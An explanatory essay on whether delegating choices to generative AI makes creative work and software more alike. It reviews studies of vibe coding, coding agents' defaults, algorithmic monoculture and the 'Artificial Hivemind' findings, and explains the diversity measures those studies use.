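# Does Delegating Judgement to AI Make Creative and Software Work More Alike?

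## What does it mean to say that AI makes creative and software work more alike?

Homogenisation is a fall in the variety of a body of work, relative to a stated comparison group or an earlier period. Critics say it is caused by generative AI, models that produce text, images, video and code on request. People now let a few widely used models make choices they used to make themselves, such as the plot of a story, the colours of a web page or the database behind an app. The critics argue that if the models choose in much the same way for everybody, the results will be similar.

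*The end of creativity*, a blog post by Hugo Daniel (2026), gives a small example from a wedding that July. The bride's friends had made her a video, using AI for the script, audio and cutscenes, and the groom's friends had independently done the same. One video was about three gifts and the other about the couple's love story, yet both flew over empty beaches and through forests and stars. Both also had a similar voiceover, in the style of a nature documentary, saying that after years of evolution scientists had yet to discover the power of such love. Most people there loved the videos but thought they were roughly the same. Daniel concludes that everyday creativity is "aggressively regressing to a mean".

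Two videos are too little evidence for that conclusion. Daniel does not name the tools, so the two groups may have used the same product or different ones. Nobody compared the pair with handmade wedding videos, which also have stock scenes. Guests are also more likely to write about two similar videos than two quite different ones. The story is still useful to think about, starting with who chose the beaches.

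### Who makes the choice

A specified choice is one the user states in the request or makes by hand. A delegated choice is one the user leaves open, so the AI model or its platform makes it. The default is whatever the model or platform supplies for a delegated choice.

Vibe coding means building software by describing it in ordinary language and accepting what the AI produces. A baker who types "a website for my bakery, warm and friendly" into a vibe-coding service specifies a trade and a mood, and delegates the layout, palette, typeface, headline and underlying technology. *Interrogating Design Homogenization in Web Vibe Coding* (Shin, Lee and colleagues, 2026) traced this process through published accounts and six popular tools. The model supplies defaults when it turns the prompt into code, because code needs a definite layout and colours and the prompt contains neither. *One Tool, One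 Taste?* (Boussioux, Zhao and Cho, 2026), a study of websites that students built on one such service, also counts the platform's own templates, components and themes as sources of defaults.

Programmers also delegate judgement when they use coding agents, which are AI systems that edit files, install software and run programs to complete a task. *What Claude Code Actually Chooses* (Ong and Vikati, 2026) describes what happens when a developer tells Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, to "add a database". The agent installs packages, writes the imports, configures the connection and commits the code, so the product it picks is the one that ships. A developer who asks for PostgreSQL by name has specified the product but has probably still delegated the column names, the indexes and what should happen when the connection fails, because no request specifies everything.

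A user can delegate a choice in the first message and specify it later. A baker who sees a beige page and asks for blue, for example, has specified a colour that was first left to the AI. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) cites an analysis of 11,579 programming sessions in which developers rarely specified a task up front and instead refined it as they went.

Existing code, rather than the model's habit, may also settle an open choice. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Precedent or Intent?*, gave coding agents built on four models a set of tasks that each allowed two equally correct solutions. Where the project held no relevant examples, all four favoured the same solution in each of six cases. Where the existing code consistently used the other solution, the agents used it too in 359 of 360 trials. They were asked to respect the project's conventions, so this was not pure delegation,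 but they were not told which solution to use.

Leaving things open can be sensible. *Human-AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls* (Castro, Gao and Martin, 2023) models a trade-off between the effort of explaining what one wants and the mismatch with one's own taste that comes from accepting the default. In the model, people with common tastes accept the default, people with less common tastes explain what they want, and people with the most unusual tastes do the job without AI.

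### Typical, or alike?

Daniel's phrase about a mean conflates two claims. The first is about typicality, which is how close a single work is to the average or most common work of its kind. Here, that means how each video compares with wedding videos in general. The second is that works are converging, which is a claim about collective diversity, or how varied a set of works is as a whole. Here, that means how the videos compare with one another.

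The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang made an early version of the typicality claim in *Why A.I. Isn't Going to Make Art*, published in The New Yorker in August 2024. He argued that a model writing a ten-thousand-word story from a short prompt has to make every choice the user did not, and that one way to do so is to average the choices other writers have made. If defaults are averages, works become both more typical and more alike. Both happen in Castro and colleagues' model, where the default is the population's mean preference. People's outputs land closer to the mean than their own tastes do, and the spread of outputs shrinks when everyone uses the AI.

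But a default can be odd. Imagine a town with twenty restaurants, of which twelve print their menus on plain white card and eight do something of their own. Next year all twenty ask the same assistant for a new menu, and each gets one laid out like a railway timetable. The town's menus are now less typical of menus in general, but also much less diverse, because they all look the same. The wedding videos are rather like those menus. A solemn documentary about evolution is not an obvious average of wedding videos, and the guests were startled because there were two of them.

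Conversely, Boussioux and colleagues point out that a collection can contain one true outlier and ninety-nine near-duplicates, so a few striking works are little evidence that the whole collection is varied. What counts as typical can also change. If the timetable menu spreads from town to town, it becomes the typical menu, and then both claims are true of it.

Two works may share their surface form (wording, naming and layout) or their approach (the underlying idea or method), and different measures of diversity detect one or the other. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (Rios-Sialer, 2026) argues that diversity is meaningful only relative to a stated context, since texts with a broad vocabulary can all convey the same meaning.

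### Outputs, finished work and whole fields

Sending one request to a model a hundred times and comparing the answers shows how similar the model's outputs are. Comparing what people hand in or publish after using AI shows how similar their finished work is. Counting all the websites launched in a year, for example, whether or not they were made with AI, shows the make-up of a field. People often quote a finding about one of these levels as if it proved something about the next. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026) makes related distinctions between sameness within one model, across models, and in texts that people and models write together.

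A person can still pick one of a model's five drafts, rewrite the ending or discard everything before the work is finished. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 coding-agent sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to share them. Only 59% of the code that agents produced survived into the developers' saved changes, and users pushed back with corrections, failure reports or interruptions in half of all turns. These interventions don't necessarily restore variety, because a developer can delete a third of the agent's lines and keep its choice of database. Developers may also be checking less. The share of sessions in which the agent wrote more than 99% of the saved code rose from under 20% to over 50% within eight months, though these developers are early adopters.

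How much AI makes people's work alike depends on which part of the job they keep. Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, asked participants for very short stories and for hypotheses about strange events, such as the stars going out one by one. When people finished a draft that the AI had written, the results were more varied than raw AI output but less varied than the work of people on their own. When the AI only offered ideas and people did the writing, the hypotheses were more varied than those of unaided people, and the stories were slightly less varied. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) notes that many experiments allow little back-and-forth with the model, and suggests that people with a stronger incentive to stand out might offset its tendency to make work more alike.

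Getting from finished work to a whole field takes one more quantity, the share of people who use the AI. Nguyen and colleagues define the variety of a field as the average difference between two works picked from it at random. If a share x of people use the AI, then

variety = (1 − x)² × D(alone) + x² × D(AI) + 2x(1 − x) × D(between)

where D(alone) is the average difference between two works made without AI, D(AI) the difference between two works made with it, and D(between) the difference between one of each. Put in some invented numbers: 0.80 for people working alone, 0.60 for AI users, and 0.95 between the groups, because the AI users do things that nobody did before. With no AI the field scores 0.80, and with everyone using it 0.60. At half and half it scores 0.20 + 0.15 + 0.475, or 0.825. So AI users can resemble one another more than other people do while the field as a whole is, for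 the time being, slightly more varied than it was. Nguyen and colleagues found several such humps when their AI drew on a mixture of models and personas. They worked out adoption by mixing finished texts in different proportions, however, and did not watch a real population take up a tool.

A similar caution applies to software. In self-contained tests, models have favoured a narrow range of libraries, the packages of ready-made code that programs borrow from. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2025) examined changes that agents proposed to real projects and found 3,988 different external packages across 7,888 proposals. Some of that variety probably came from the projects rather than the agents, since the agents added an entirely new dependency in only 1.3% of cases.

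### Better one by one, narrower together

Ten cooks enter a competition. Left alone, they would make ten different dishes, which the judges would mark between four and seven. An AI assistant suggests the same mushroom risotto to each of them, which would score an eight, and they all take the advice. Each cook gets a higher mark and the average rises, but all ten dishes are now the same, even though nobody made a mistake.

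Nguyen and colleagues report this pattern in their simpler set-ups. As more people use the AI, average quality rises and collective diversity falls, most steeply if people just copy what they get. The best-known experiment on AI-assisted story writing found much the same. The loss of diversity is hard for individual users to notice. The wedding guests happened to see two websites, but Boussioux and colleagues observe that the builder of a website sees only one, and only the platform has access to them all.

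The best-known argument that a narrower collection can also be a worse one comes from hiring. Algorithmic monoculture is the reliance of many decision-makers on the same algorithm. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) imagine two firms that hire from the same pool in random order, each taking the best remaining applicant on its list. Each firm can rank the applicants itself, with its own errors, or use a shared algorithm that makes fewer. If both use the algorithm, the second firm takes the next applicant on the same list, so if the list wrongly ranks a weak applicant first or second, one of the firms hires that applicant. With separate lists, the second firm may find a good applicant whom the other list missed. When the algorithm is only somewhat better than the firms' own judgement, each firm can still do best by using it whatever its rival does.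 Both then adopt it, and both make worse hires, on average, than if neither had. The loss can be tiny. In a computed case with three firms and four applicants, each firm's hire is worth about 0.551 with the shared algorithm and 0.552 without it. In another, with two firms and three applicants, the total falls by about 4%.

The result does not always hold. If the algorithm is accurate enough, everyone gains, and under one standard model of ranking errors, sharing a list does no harm. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives an upper limit on the possible loss in a hiring market and concludes that monoculture there does not seem a serious risk to overall welfare.

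Moreover, writers and programmers make things rather than pick them from a fixed pool. *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI* (Raghavan, 2024) extends the argument to creative markets using Scattergories, a word game in which an answer scores only if no other player gives it. Two players who consult the same chatbot will tend to get the same valid answers, which then don't score. A player who realises this has a reason to try a different chatbot or look for rarer answers. Competition therefore pushes players back toward variety, though in Raghavan's model not as far as would be best for them as a group. This assumes that makers are worse off when their work resembles other people's, which isn't true of friends making a wedding video.

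### What else makes work look alike

Work can grow more alike without AI, for example because of fashion. Porter (2026), in the design magazine article *Everything looks the same. Now what?*, describes AI as "speeding up the blanding trend", which implies that the trend had already begun. A before-and-after comparison cannot separate AI's effect from that of fashion. Separating them requires a baseline, the level of similarity to expect without AI, and the most useful baseline is the work of people who do the same task in the same months without AI.

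Shared frameworks can also make work more alike. Websites were already growing more similar after 2007, partly because their builders used the same code libraries and had to design for the same phones. A model that uses a popular framework may be continuing that earlier trend. Boussioux and colleagues acknowledge that their study cannot separate the model's tendencies from the platform's templates, general web conventions, or the students' instructions and tastes.

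Work can also become more alike on average because new people start making it. Shin and colleagues write about "lay creators", people without technical skills who can now build a website by asking for one. If three hundred beginners add simple, similar pages to a field of a hundred professional sites, the average similarity rises, even though the professional sites are all still there and unchanged. Similarly, the friends at Daniel's wedding might not have made a video without AI.

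Finally, some tasks have few good answers. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025) sorts requests into eight types, from questions with a single correct answer to creative writing and advice. A model should vary its jokes, but it should give the same answer every time it is asked to name the largest Spanish-speaking country. A good deal of programming is closer to the factual question. There are only a few sound ways to store a password, so if more programs now use one of them, that may simply mean that fewer programmers are getting it wrong.

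## How can the sameness of a body of work be measured?

To measure sameness, a researcher chooses a score for how different any two works are, then a statistic that reduces thousands of those scores to one number. The same collection can look narrower under one pair of choices and unchanged under another.

### Scoring a pair

The simplest scores compare words. Jain and colleagues use this one, among others:

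vocabulary distance = 1 − (number of words in both texts) / (number of words in either text)

One method scores two texts by the share of their distinct words that appear in only one of them. "The river slept" and "the river froze" share two words out of four, so they score 0.5. "The river slept" and "the stream dozed" share one out of five and score 0.8, although they mean almost the same thing. Another method joins two texts and runs them through a file compressor. The compressor saves space on repeated passages, so two similar texts shrink more than two different ones.

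To compare meaning rather than wording, researchers mostly use embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, usually hundreds or thousands of them, that a trained model computes for a text, image or program so that similar items lie close together. The usual score for two embeddings, a and b, is cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) / (|a| × |b|)

Here a₁ is the first number in a's list. If each list is drawn as an arrow, |a| is the length of a's arrow, and the score depends only on the angle between the two arrows. With two numbers per list, (3, 4) and (4, 3) point in nearly the same direction and score 24/25, or 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) are at right angles and score 0. Cosine distance is one minus cosine similarity.

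### Averages and nearest neighbours

The most common statistic is the average distance between two works in the collection. Ecologists call it Rao's quadratic entropy:

Q = (1/n²) × the sum of d(i, j) over all works i and j

where n is the number of works and d(i, j) is the distance between two of them. This version includes each work's zero distance from itself, which hardly matters in a large collection. Nguyen and colleagues' measure of a field's variety is an average of the same kind.

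The average distance between items can be high even in a collection that most people would call repetitive. Mironov and Prokhorenkova (2024), in *Measuring Diversity*, place sixteen points in a square with sides of length 1. With four points stacked on each corner, the average distance between points is 0.91, the highest possible for any arrangement. With the points spread out over the square, it is only 0.71. If the points were stories, four plots told four times each would score as more diverse than sixteen different plots.

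An average also hides near-copies. The alternative is to find each work's closest match:

nearest-neighbour similarity of i = the highest similarity between i and any other work

Boussioux and colleagues computed both the average similarity between sites and each site's similarity to its closest match for their 73 student websites, on a scale where identical pages score 100. Pairs of sites scored 23 on average, but the median score for a site's closest match was 49. One close match barely changes a site's average, because that average also includes 71 other pairs.

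The nearest-neighbour statistic has the opposite fault, because it compares each work only with its closest match. Seventy-two websites that formed 36 identical pairs would get the top score for sameness, despite having 36 different designs. The score also tends to rise as a collection grows, because each added work could be a closer match for the others.

### Counting types

Sometimes works fall into clear types, such as the tool a project uses or the plot a story follows. If p is the share of works that belong to a type, then

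H = −(sum of p × ln p over all types)

effective number = exp(H)

H is the Shannon entropy. The quantity −ln p is large when a type is rare, so H is the average rarity of the works, which is roughly how Rios-Sialer describes diversity in general. The exponential of H converts this average into a count, the effective number of types. For five types, that number is five if they are equally common and lower if they are not.

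Suppose ten software projects each choose one of five databases. Three projects choose the first database, three the second, two the third, one the fourth and one the fifth. The shares are 0.3, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, so H is about 1.50 and the effective number is about 4.5. The next year, ten new projects leave the choice to a coding agent. The agent picks the first database for eight projects and two other databases for one project each. The shares are now 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, so H is about 0.64 and the effective number is about 1.9.

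The number of products falls from five to three, but this understates the change because it gives a product with one user the same weight as a product with eight. The effective number falls by 58%. Friedman and Dieng (2022) note in *The Vendi Score* that effective numbers can be compared this way because doubling the number of equally common types doubles the score.

But 1.9 is also very close to 2.0, the score of a market split evenly between two products, and the two markets are quite different for a company trying to sell the second product. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, therefore consider the effective number alongside the share of the most common type, which is 80% here.

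The inverse Simpson index, one of several other kinds of effective number, is 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares. It gives more weight to common types than the entropy formula does, and in the database example it falls from 4.2 to 1.5. When Boussioux and colleagues grouped their websites by layout, the effective number of designs was 8.0 by the entropy formula and 6.0 by the inverse Simpson index.

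Someone also has to decide what counts as a type. If two of the five products are versions of the same database, counting them as one type lowers the score even though no project has changed its choice. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) notes that the classical effective numbers ignore how similar the types are. Five slightly different grids of cards count for as much as five layouts with nothing in common.

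### Counting directions

Two further statistics work straight from the embeddings and need no types. To compute the effective rank, treat the embeddings as a cloud of points. Find the direction in which the cloud varies most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. If pₖ is the share of the total variation that lies along direction k, then

effective rank = exp(−(sum of pₖ × ln pₖ))

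Effective rank applies the effective-number formula to directions instead of types. A pencil-shaped cloud of points scores close to 1, and a round ball in three dimensions scores 3. The size of the cloud makes no difference, so a tight cluster of near-identical works can have a high effective rank if their small differences point in many directions. Schaeffer and colleagues found an example when they asked fifteen models for metaphors about twelve topics. Time was the least varied topic by the average distance between answers from the same model, but the second most varied by effective rank.

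The Vendi score, which Friedman and Dieng introduced, starts from a table K that holds the similarity of every pair of works, with 1 for each work compared with itself. Let λ₁, λ₂ and so on be the eigenvalues of K/n, which give the share of the whole table that each independent pattern of similarity accounts for. Then

Vendi score = exp(−(sum of λ × ln λ))

The Vendi score is n if all n works are completely different and 1 if they are all identical. It is also an effective rank, but Schaeffer and colleagues subtract the average work before computing theirs, which leaves only the differences between works. The Vendi score keeps what the works have in common, so a tight cluster scores close to 1.

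An invented example shows how much the results can differ depending on the statistic used. Eight cafés have websites in four styles, with two cafés to a style. Sites in the same style are identical, and sites in different styles are 0.6 apart. A year later only two styles are left, with four cafés each, and the two styles are 0.9 apart.

| Statistic | Four styles | Two styles |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance (Q) | 0.45 | 0.45 |
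| Nearest-neighbour similarity | 1 | 1 |
| Effective number of styles | 4 | 2 |
| Effective rank | 3 | 1 |
| Vendi score | 3.3 | 2.0 |

The average stays level because 24 pairs of unlike sites, each 0.6 apart, have become 16 pairs, each 0.9 apart, and both sets total 14.4. Nearest-neighbour similarity stays level because every site already had an identical match. Anyone relying on these two measures would miss the loss of half the styles.

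Average distance also does poorly in more realistic tests. In *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) built collections of 10,000 items, varying one property at a time: the number of categories, how evenly the items filled them, or how far apart the categories were. They then tested whether 21 statistics ranked the collections correctly. Average distance did fairly well on simulated points but only about half as well on sentences from Wikipedia, and Su and colleagues advise against using it. Graph entropy, which is computed from a network of links between the items, did best overall, followed by the Vendi score. None of the 21 statistics responded to just one of the three properties, so a fall in any of these scores does not show which property has changed.

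The Vendi score can also mislead. Mironov and Prokhorenkova give a case with three points on a circle in which moving one point further from the other two lowers the score from 1.941 to 1.916. This happens because the score rewards separate directions, and points on nearly opposite sides of a circle lie almost along a single line through its centre. Mironov and Prokhorenkova argue that a diversity score should rise whenever any distance rises, penalise duplicates, and not jump when a distance changes slightly. None of the existing measures they examined does all three. They constructed two that do, but both take too long to compute to be practical. The counterexample doesn't show how often the Vendi score fails, and the score's good results in Su and colleagues' tests suggest that this failure may not matter much on ordinary text.

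### Within one source, between sources, and in the pool

A single figure for a whole collection also doesn't show where the variety comes from. Schaeffer and colleagues borrow a distinction from ecology, illustrated by two forests with the same fifty tree species. In one forest, every small plot contains all fifty species, while in the other, each plot contains only one, which varies between plots. A survey of the whole forest gives the same result for both.

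Ecologists therefore report three scales. Alpha diversity is the average variety within a plot, beta diversity is how much the plots differ from one another, and gamma diversity is the variety of the whole forest. For average cosine distance the three fit together exactly, provided that every source contributes the same number of works and that beta is the spread of the sources' average positions:

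Q(pool) = Q(within) + Q(between)

In the metaphor experiment, each model was a plot. The average distance was 0.191 within a model and 0.341 in the pool, so differences between models accounted for the remaining 0.150. A typical model's own answers therefore contained more than half of the variation in the pool. Effective rank can't be split into within-model and between-model parts that sum to the total.

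A user who wants more variety from AI can get it by switching models if each model repeats itself but the models differ from one another. Switching helps little if every model covers the same range, even if each model's output is varied.

Variety can be measured within each person's work, between people, and across the whole pool of work. Suppose five illustrators, each with a different style, start using an image generator, and soon each of them works in all five styles. If the five styles remain equally common, the pool as a whole is as varied as before. Each illustrator's range has grown from one style to five, but the illustrators no longer differ from one another, so a client can't choose one of them for a look the others don't offer. An experiment that collects only one picture or story from each person cannot detect this change, because it doesn't measure how varied each person's own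 work is.

### Same names or same method

The need to measure surface form and approach separately is clearest in programs. Suppose Ana predicts house prices by fitting a straight line, using the lines `model = LinearRegression()` and `model.fit(data, prices)`. Ben keeps Ana's variable names but swaps in `RandomForestRegressor`, a method that averages the predictions of many decision trees. Cleo fits a straight line as Ana does, but writes `guess`, `homes` and `cost` where Ana has `model`, `data` and `prices`. By vocabulary distance, Ana's program is 0.33 from Ben's and 0.75 from Cleo's, so Ben's counts as the closer match even though Cleo's does the same thing as Ana's.

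*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (Burtch, 2026) ran a larger version of this test before measuring how similar real contest entries were. Burtch wrote 25 programs, one for each combination of five machine-learning methods and five sets of variable names, and measured the distance between every pair in two ways. One measure, TF-IDF, compares the words and word pairs in the code and gives more weight to those that are rare in the collection. The other compares embeddings from Voyage code-3, a model trained to search for code by what it does. Programs with the same method and different names were 0.75 apart by TF-IDF and only 0.03 apart by Voyage. Programs with different methods and the same names were 0.10 apart by TF-IDF and 0.27 by Voyage.

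The two scores separated names from methods perfectly, but the test was easy because Burtch kept everything else in the programs fixed, whereas real programs differ in many ways at once. He notes that embeddings built from a program's structure, or from what it does when it runs, might give different results.

*Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (2023) counts the short runs of words in a set of essays and divides the number of different ones by the total, so essays that repeat one another get a low score. It then does the same with the essays' key points. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, use 25 measures, including sentence grammar, the use of lists and headings, and the way a response opens and closes.

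### Similar compared with what?

A cosine similarity of 0.7 can't be interpreted by itself, because the scale varies from one embedding model to another and some models place everything fairly close together. In Burtch's data, two programs picked at random were only 0.47 apart on the raw Voyage scale, so he subtracted the average embedding from each program's embedding before comparing them. This removes most of what all the programs share. Boussioux and colleagues also warn that their score of 49 does not mean that people would see two pages as 49% alike.

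A similarity score needs a suitable baseline, because a poor one can make varied work look alike. One well-known study of AI models compared answers to the same request with answers to unrelated requests. Answers to the same request share a subject, so they tend to be more alike even when their ideas differ. Schaeffer and colleagues found that answers to unrelated requests had a median similarity of about 0.11. Pairs of answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, had a median of 0.70 to 0.72, depending on how the researchers sorted the ideas. Answering the same question can therefore account for most of the gap between 0.11 and a high score such as 0.8, the threshold that the original study used.

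This stricter baseline may be somewhat too strict because all the answers in it came from AI models, and any writing style the models share would raise it. Answers from people would avoid that problem, but people repeat one another too. Many would complete "as busy as a …" the same way. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot in which paid online participants answered three requests, but did not use the submissions because they suspected that most were AI-written.

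Qiu and colleagues build their baseline into the formula. To find out how far different models resemble one another, they compute

N = (D(random) − D(between models)) / (D(random) − D(within a model))

where D is an average distance and the random pairs come from all models and all requests. N is 1 if two models' answers to a request are as close as two answers from one model, and 0 if they are as far apart as random pairs. For 18 models N was 0.905 on embeddings but 0.341 on BLEU, which measures overlap in short runs of words.

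The embedding figure looks like near-total agreement largely because it uses random pairs as the reference point. Random pairs were 0.895 apart on average, compared with 0.176 for answers from different models and 0.101 for answers from the same model. Answers from different models were therefore about 74% further apart than answers from the same model, but that difference looks very small next to the distance between random pairs.

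### Length, sample size and human judgement

Scores can also change for reasons unrelated to sameness, such as the length of a text. A longer text repeats more of its words, so the share of different words in it tends to fall even if the writer is no less inventive. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) concludes that comparisons of diversity are reliable only if they account for length. Schaeffer and colleagues found that rewording a request made the answers more varied. Some rewordings also tripled the length of the answers, but the one that added the most variety produced the shortest answers, so length could not explain the gain.

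Sample size also affects these measures. A sample of ten projects can contain at most ten different databases, and effective rank rises as works are added, because each can introduce a new direction by chance. Burtch dealt with this by drawing 50 programs at random from every contest, repeating the draw three times and averaging the results. For the Vendi score, Friedman and Dieng cite a proof that the error in the underlying entropy shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size, so halving that error takes about four times as many works.

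Measured sameness also depends on the embedding model. Su and colleagues repeated their Wikipedia test with three models that represent meaning. With one, average distance was poor at detecting either the number of categories or how evenly they were filled. With another it was reasonable at both, and with the third it was good at detecting evenness but poor at detecting number. A fourth model, designed to represent writing style, could not detect the differences in topic at all. A finding that holds for only one embedding model may therefore be due more to the model than to the work.

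The most direct way to check an automatic measure of similarity is to compare it with people's ratings. Qiu and colleagues had eight annotators rate 90 pairs of AI responses, some edited to vary the form, for similarity of meaning and of form. Embedding similarity had a correlation of 0.417 with the ratings of meaning, where 1 would mean that the two rankings matched perfectly. Matching the responses sentence by sentence, with the same embedding model, raised this to 0.606. Embedding similarity had a correlation of only 0.140 with the ratings of form, too weak to distinguish from chance. One pair had an embedding similarity of 0.852, but the annotators gave it three out of five for meaning and one for form.

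Schaeffer and colleagues tested cosine similarity against labels from an AI model, which sorted the answers to 15 requests by their main idea. For a typical request, two answers that shared a main idea had a higher cosine similarity than two that did not about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

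## Do AI models give the same answers to open-ended requests?

AI models often repeat themselves when a request has many good answers, and models from different companies often give similar answers. In the few tests that also included people, the models' answers were more alike than the people's. How similar the answers are depends heavily on the request and the measure, and the best-known study's conclusions are stronger than its evidence supports. All of these studies are of raw model output rather than people's finished work.

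### The Artificial Hivemind

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) searched a public collection of chatbot conversations and found 26,070 users' requests with no single right answer, such as requests for a motto or a product description. They gave 100 of these to more than 70 models, 25 of which the paper describes in detail, and collected 50 answers to each request from each model. They set the temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are, high enough for the answers to vary.

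Even so, a model's 50 answers to the same request were usually similar. Their average cosine similarity was above 0.8 for 79% of the combinations of model and request. Answers from different models were almost as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82 depending on the pair. The paper reports these averages as percentages, but 82% means an average similarity of 0.82, not that 82% of the answers matched.

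A few answers used the same wording. Two Qwen models proposed the same motto for a self-help page, "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself". This is not so surprising, since both models come from one developer. But DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o, which come from different companies, both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our" to describe a range of phone cases.

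The paper's main example is a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues plotted the answers from all 25 models on a flat map and saw two clusters, a large one in which time is a river and a smaller one in which it is a weaver. For each request, they also found the 50 answers that were most similar to one another, which came from about eight different models on average. If every model had its own way of answering, all 50 would have come from a single model.

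### What survives the re-analysis

Schaeffer and colleagues re-examined these results, partly using answers that Jiang and colleagues had shared from 43 of the original models. They found that a score above 0.8 is weaker evidence of similar ideas than it appears, because answers to the same request typically score about 0.70 to 0.72 even when their ideas differ. Between 20% and 32% of pairs with different ideas score above 0.8, depending on how one sorts the ideas. The lowest average score between two models in the original study was 0.71, which is about typical for two answers with different ideas.

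That doesn't account for everything, because in one of the original runs 61.2% of pairs passed 0.8, two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas. The ratio is rough because the paper's text describes the 61.2% as a share of pairs, while the chart's caption describes averages for whole requests. The ratio also doesn't show that models are more alike than people, since any collection in which some answers share an idea, including one written by people, will score higher than a baseline made only of different ideas.

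Neither study has a human baseline, since Jiang and colleagues collected none and Schaeffer and colleagues could not use their pilot. This matters particularly for the river, because people might choose it nearly as often as the models do. It has been a familiar image of time since Heraclitus, about 2,500 years ago.

The evidence for the two clusters is weaker. Schaeffer and colleagues gave almost the same request to 15 mostly newer models and had another AI model, Claude Fable 5, record what each of the 750 answers compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the answers and a weaver in 13.6%, fewer than a sculptor or a pickpocket. Of the answers from the original 43 models, 90.2% compared time to a river and only 3.3% to weaving.

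One metaphor dominated and the many others were rare, so the answers were hardly more varied than two clusters would be. Much of the apparent variety came from five models that tend to list several metaphors. Among the 617 answers that gave only one metaphor, 85% used the river, and the effective number of metaphors was about 1.9.

Answers about time are unusually repetitive, however. Schaeffer and colleagues separately sorted answers on all twelve of their topics by main idea. The most common idea accounted for 68% of the answers about time and over 70% of those about change, but only 23% of those about nature. A paper that opened with metaphors about nature would have made a weaker impression.

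The finding about eight models is also hard to interpret. If the models were impossible to tell apart, the 50 most similar answers would effectively be a random draw from the pool of 1,250. Each of the 25 models would have about a 12.5% chance of being missing from the draw, so about 22 models (25 × 0.875) would appear in it. If the models were completely distinct, all 50 answers would come from one model. The observed eight is closer to one than to 22, but nobody has worked out what number to expect from 25 writers who are as varied as one would like.

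The original paper is more cautious about several of these points in its appendices than in its main text. It acknowledges there that the division into river and weaver may oversimplify, that some convergence between models is "statistically expected", and that embedding similarity may miss some creative variation.

### Asking for something less obvious

Jiang and colleagues tested whether min-p, a method of choosing words, would make the models' answers more varied without retraining. Most of the repetition remained, and they concluded that the models' training needed to change. But Schaeffer and colleagues point out that one method's failure is little evidence that others would fail, and min-p may never have increased diversity. They tried rewording the request instead.

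They wrote five alternatives to "Write a metaphor about…", chose them before seeing any results, and gave each one to all 15 models on all 12 topics. One asked for an original metaphor without clichés, for example, and another told the model to work out what most models would say and then avoid it. The most effective one told the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery. These are its results, averaged over the topics with all the models' answers pooled:

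| Measure | Plain request | Poet request |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance | 0.341 | 0.443 |
| Effective rank | 43.7 | 120.2 |
| Share of the most common idea, among answers sorted into an idea | 48% | 34% |
| Effective number of ideas | 3.3 | 4.0 |

The embeddings became much more varied, and the most common idea appeared less often. The number of ideas also rose, but the increase was too small and uneven across topics to distinguish from chance. The models may have mostly expressed the same ideas in new ways.

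The count may also have missed new ideas. It included only ideas that appeared in at least ten of the hundred answers sampled for a topic. Answers that fitted none of these ideas made up 20% of the answers to the plain request and roughly 40% of the answers to the two rewordings that Schaeffer and colleagues checked. Some may have been good, rare metaphors and others just odd, but the method can't separate them. No one rated whether the reworded requests produced better or worse metaphors.

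The rewordings made each model's own answers more varied but did little to increase the average distance between models. The models' typical answers moved slightly closer together under four of the five rewordings. However, the effective rank of the typical answers rose under all five, meaning that they spread in more directions.

### Compared with people

The best direct comparison with people comes from Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*. They gave three standard creativity tests to 22 models and 102 people. One test asks for unusual uses for everyday objects, such as a fork or a pair of trousers. Another gives a starting word, such as "snow", and asks for a chain of up to 20 words, each suggested by the one before. The third asks for ten nouns that are as unrelated as possible. Because the answers are mostly short lists, any phrasing habits the models share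 do less to inflate the similarity.

The main statistical analyses used only seven models, each from a different company, because models from the same company may resemble one another due to shared data and training methods. Individually, the models were about as original as the average person, or slightly more so, on most of the tests. But their answers were much more similar to one another than people's answers were.

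The two results are compatible because answers can each be good and still be alike. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of the noun test in which "ocean" appeared in more than 90% of the models' lists.

Wenger and Kenett recruited their participants online, so some may have used a chatbot to answer, the problem that caused Schaeffer and colleagues' pilot to fail. Wenger and Kenett removed 12 of the original 114 people for answering suspiciously fast or failing attention checks. Any remaining chatbot use would probably have made the human answers more alike and narrowed the gap with the models, so it is unlikely to explain the result.

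The study later appeared in PNAS Nexus. Dolan (2026) reports in *Scientists tested the creativity of AI models* that a higher temperature made the models' answers more varied but soon turned them into gibberish. Telling the models to be bold and creative made individual answers slightly more original, but the models still resembled one another. Wenger and Kenett found that such instructions increased variety slightly, but the models' answers still varied much less than people's.

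The seven models tested are a small sample, and all date from 2024 or earlier. The tests are brief verbal exercises. The results are good evidence that models draw on a narrower range of ideas than people do when asked for uses for a fork, but weaker evidence that they do so when writing novels or business plans.

### One word at a time

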